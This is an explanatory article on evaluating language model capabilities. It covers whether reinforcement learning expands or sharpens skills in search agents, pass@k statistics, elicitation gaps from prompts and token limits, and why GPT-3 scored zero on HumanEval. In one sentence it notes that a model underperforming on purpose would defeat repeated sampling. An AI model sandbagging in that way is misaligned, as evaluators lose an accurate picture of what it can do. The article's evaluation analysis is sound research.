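According to Sun and colleagues, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills rather than adding new ones when problems are easier or the training set-up is weaker. They tested transfer using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems but did badly when a problem required a qualitatively different solution.

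### Agents that can gather information

More samples can't replace information that a model has no way to obtain. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of tool use. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director and then search for that person. If it can search only once and doesn't already know the director, more attempts won't help much. For a coding agent, T could be the number of times it may run the tests and revise its program.

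The researchers used 200 questions to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search tool, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation of expert examples. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds.

| Type of problem | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
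| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the agent gained five problems and lost one after reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent can do, the opposite of the usual finding in mathematics. The gap between the trained agent and the starting model also widened as k grew.

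The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it may appear. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the same agent gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how much the set of solved problems changes by chance. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so one of two equally able models would often solve it when the other didn't. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the two training methods. On dependent searches, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the imitating agent didn't, while the imitating agent solved only one that the other didn't.

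Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts, which includes any problem with a success probability above zero, but they measured only success within 64 attempts. They explain the gains by saying that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already used, and that the agent got better at combining the information it retrieved. By the terms used here, that sounds like bringing out a latent ability. A user may not care whether the agent went from one success in 1,000 to one in ten or started from a true zero, but the difference matters to anyone trying to infer what an untrained model could become.

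### What a score of zero can mean

An evaluator who sees no passes has several explanations to rule out before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

| Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|
| Too few samples | Draw more, or report the largest p consistent with the failures |
| Wrong format, or an answer cut off early | Read some failures and raise the token limit |
| Poor prompt | Reword it, or add correct worked examples |
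| Missing tools | Let the model run code, search or see test results |
| Lack of training | Fine-tune on a small set of similar problems |

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score with the best elicitation anyone has tried and its score under ordinary settings. It can be large even for well-known models on an easy benchmark. In Jadhav and colleagues' test, rewording the HumanEval+ prompts moved o3-mini's score by more than 30 points. That difference is between the worst and best wordings, so it overstates what a sensible default prompt would lose. It would probably also shrink on new problems, because the highest and lowest of 27 scores partly reflect how well or badly those wordings happened to suit these problems.

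The token limit can matter as much as the prompt. Yang compared DeepScaleR and ProRL with their shared starting model on 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, both trained models had a higher pass@1 than the starting model. With a limit of about 2,000, half of the starting model's answers were cut off, as were 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers. Both trained models then had a lower pass@k than the starting model at every k up to 64. Extra attempts didn't put the trained models ahead again, because an answer that needs 4,000 tokens will fail every time under a 2,000-token limit.

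A tight token limit can also exaggerate the benefit of training. On 1,000 mathematics problems, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model at one attempt was 19.1 points with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 8.3 with 16,000 and 7.6 with 32,000. More than half of the apparent benefit at the lowest limit came from cutting off the starting model's longer answers. In another pair, the starting model failed to finish 78% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can raise such a model's score by teaching it to finish its answers, which is useful but is weak evidence that it learned to solve harder problems.

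In an early test of how prompts affect code quality, Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave Codex three solved problems before each HumanEval task. In one version the solutions were correct, and in another they contained subtle bugs such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even when instructed to write correct code, and the difference grew with model size. The same model did better after correct examples, so its lower score understated its ability. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text will follow buggy code with more buggy code, and larger models are better at matching what came before. This is more plausible than unfamiliar input causing the errors, which the researchers thought unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of faulty code.

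Repeated sampling would also fail to reveal the ability of a model that underperforms on purpose.

### GPT-3's zero

GPT-3's score of 0% on HumanEval is harder to interpret, but its training seems to be the reason. GPT-Neo solved some HumanEval problems with far fewer parameters, so GPT-3 wasn't too small, and about 8% of GPT-Neo's training text was code from GitHub. Too few samples can't be the main reason for GPT-3's score, because 100 attempts per problem barely helped. Badly formed code explains at most part of it, since many of GPT-3's programs for introductory APPS problems had no syntax errors.

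Training on code could have either brought out an ability that GPT-3 already had or created a new one. When building Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues compared models that started from GPT's weights with models that started from scratch, and found that the GPT weights did not improve the final result. Training on code is the more likely source of the skill in Codex, because it was enough to teach the skill to a network that had learned nothing else.

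GPT-3 may still have had some latent ability to program. Models that started from GPT's weights learned faster, so those weights contained something useful, and a very large training set could have eliminated any advantage by the end. But Codex's training was extensive, using 100 billion tokens, a third as many as GPT-3's own training. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a few hundred short, correct programs and testing it again would have been more informative. A score close to Codex's would have suggested that GPT-3 already had the ability, while a score still near zero would have suggested that it had yet to learn it.
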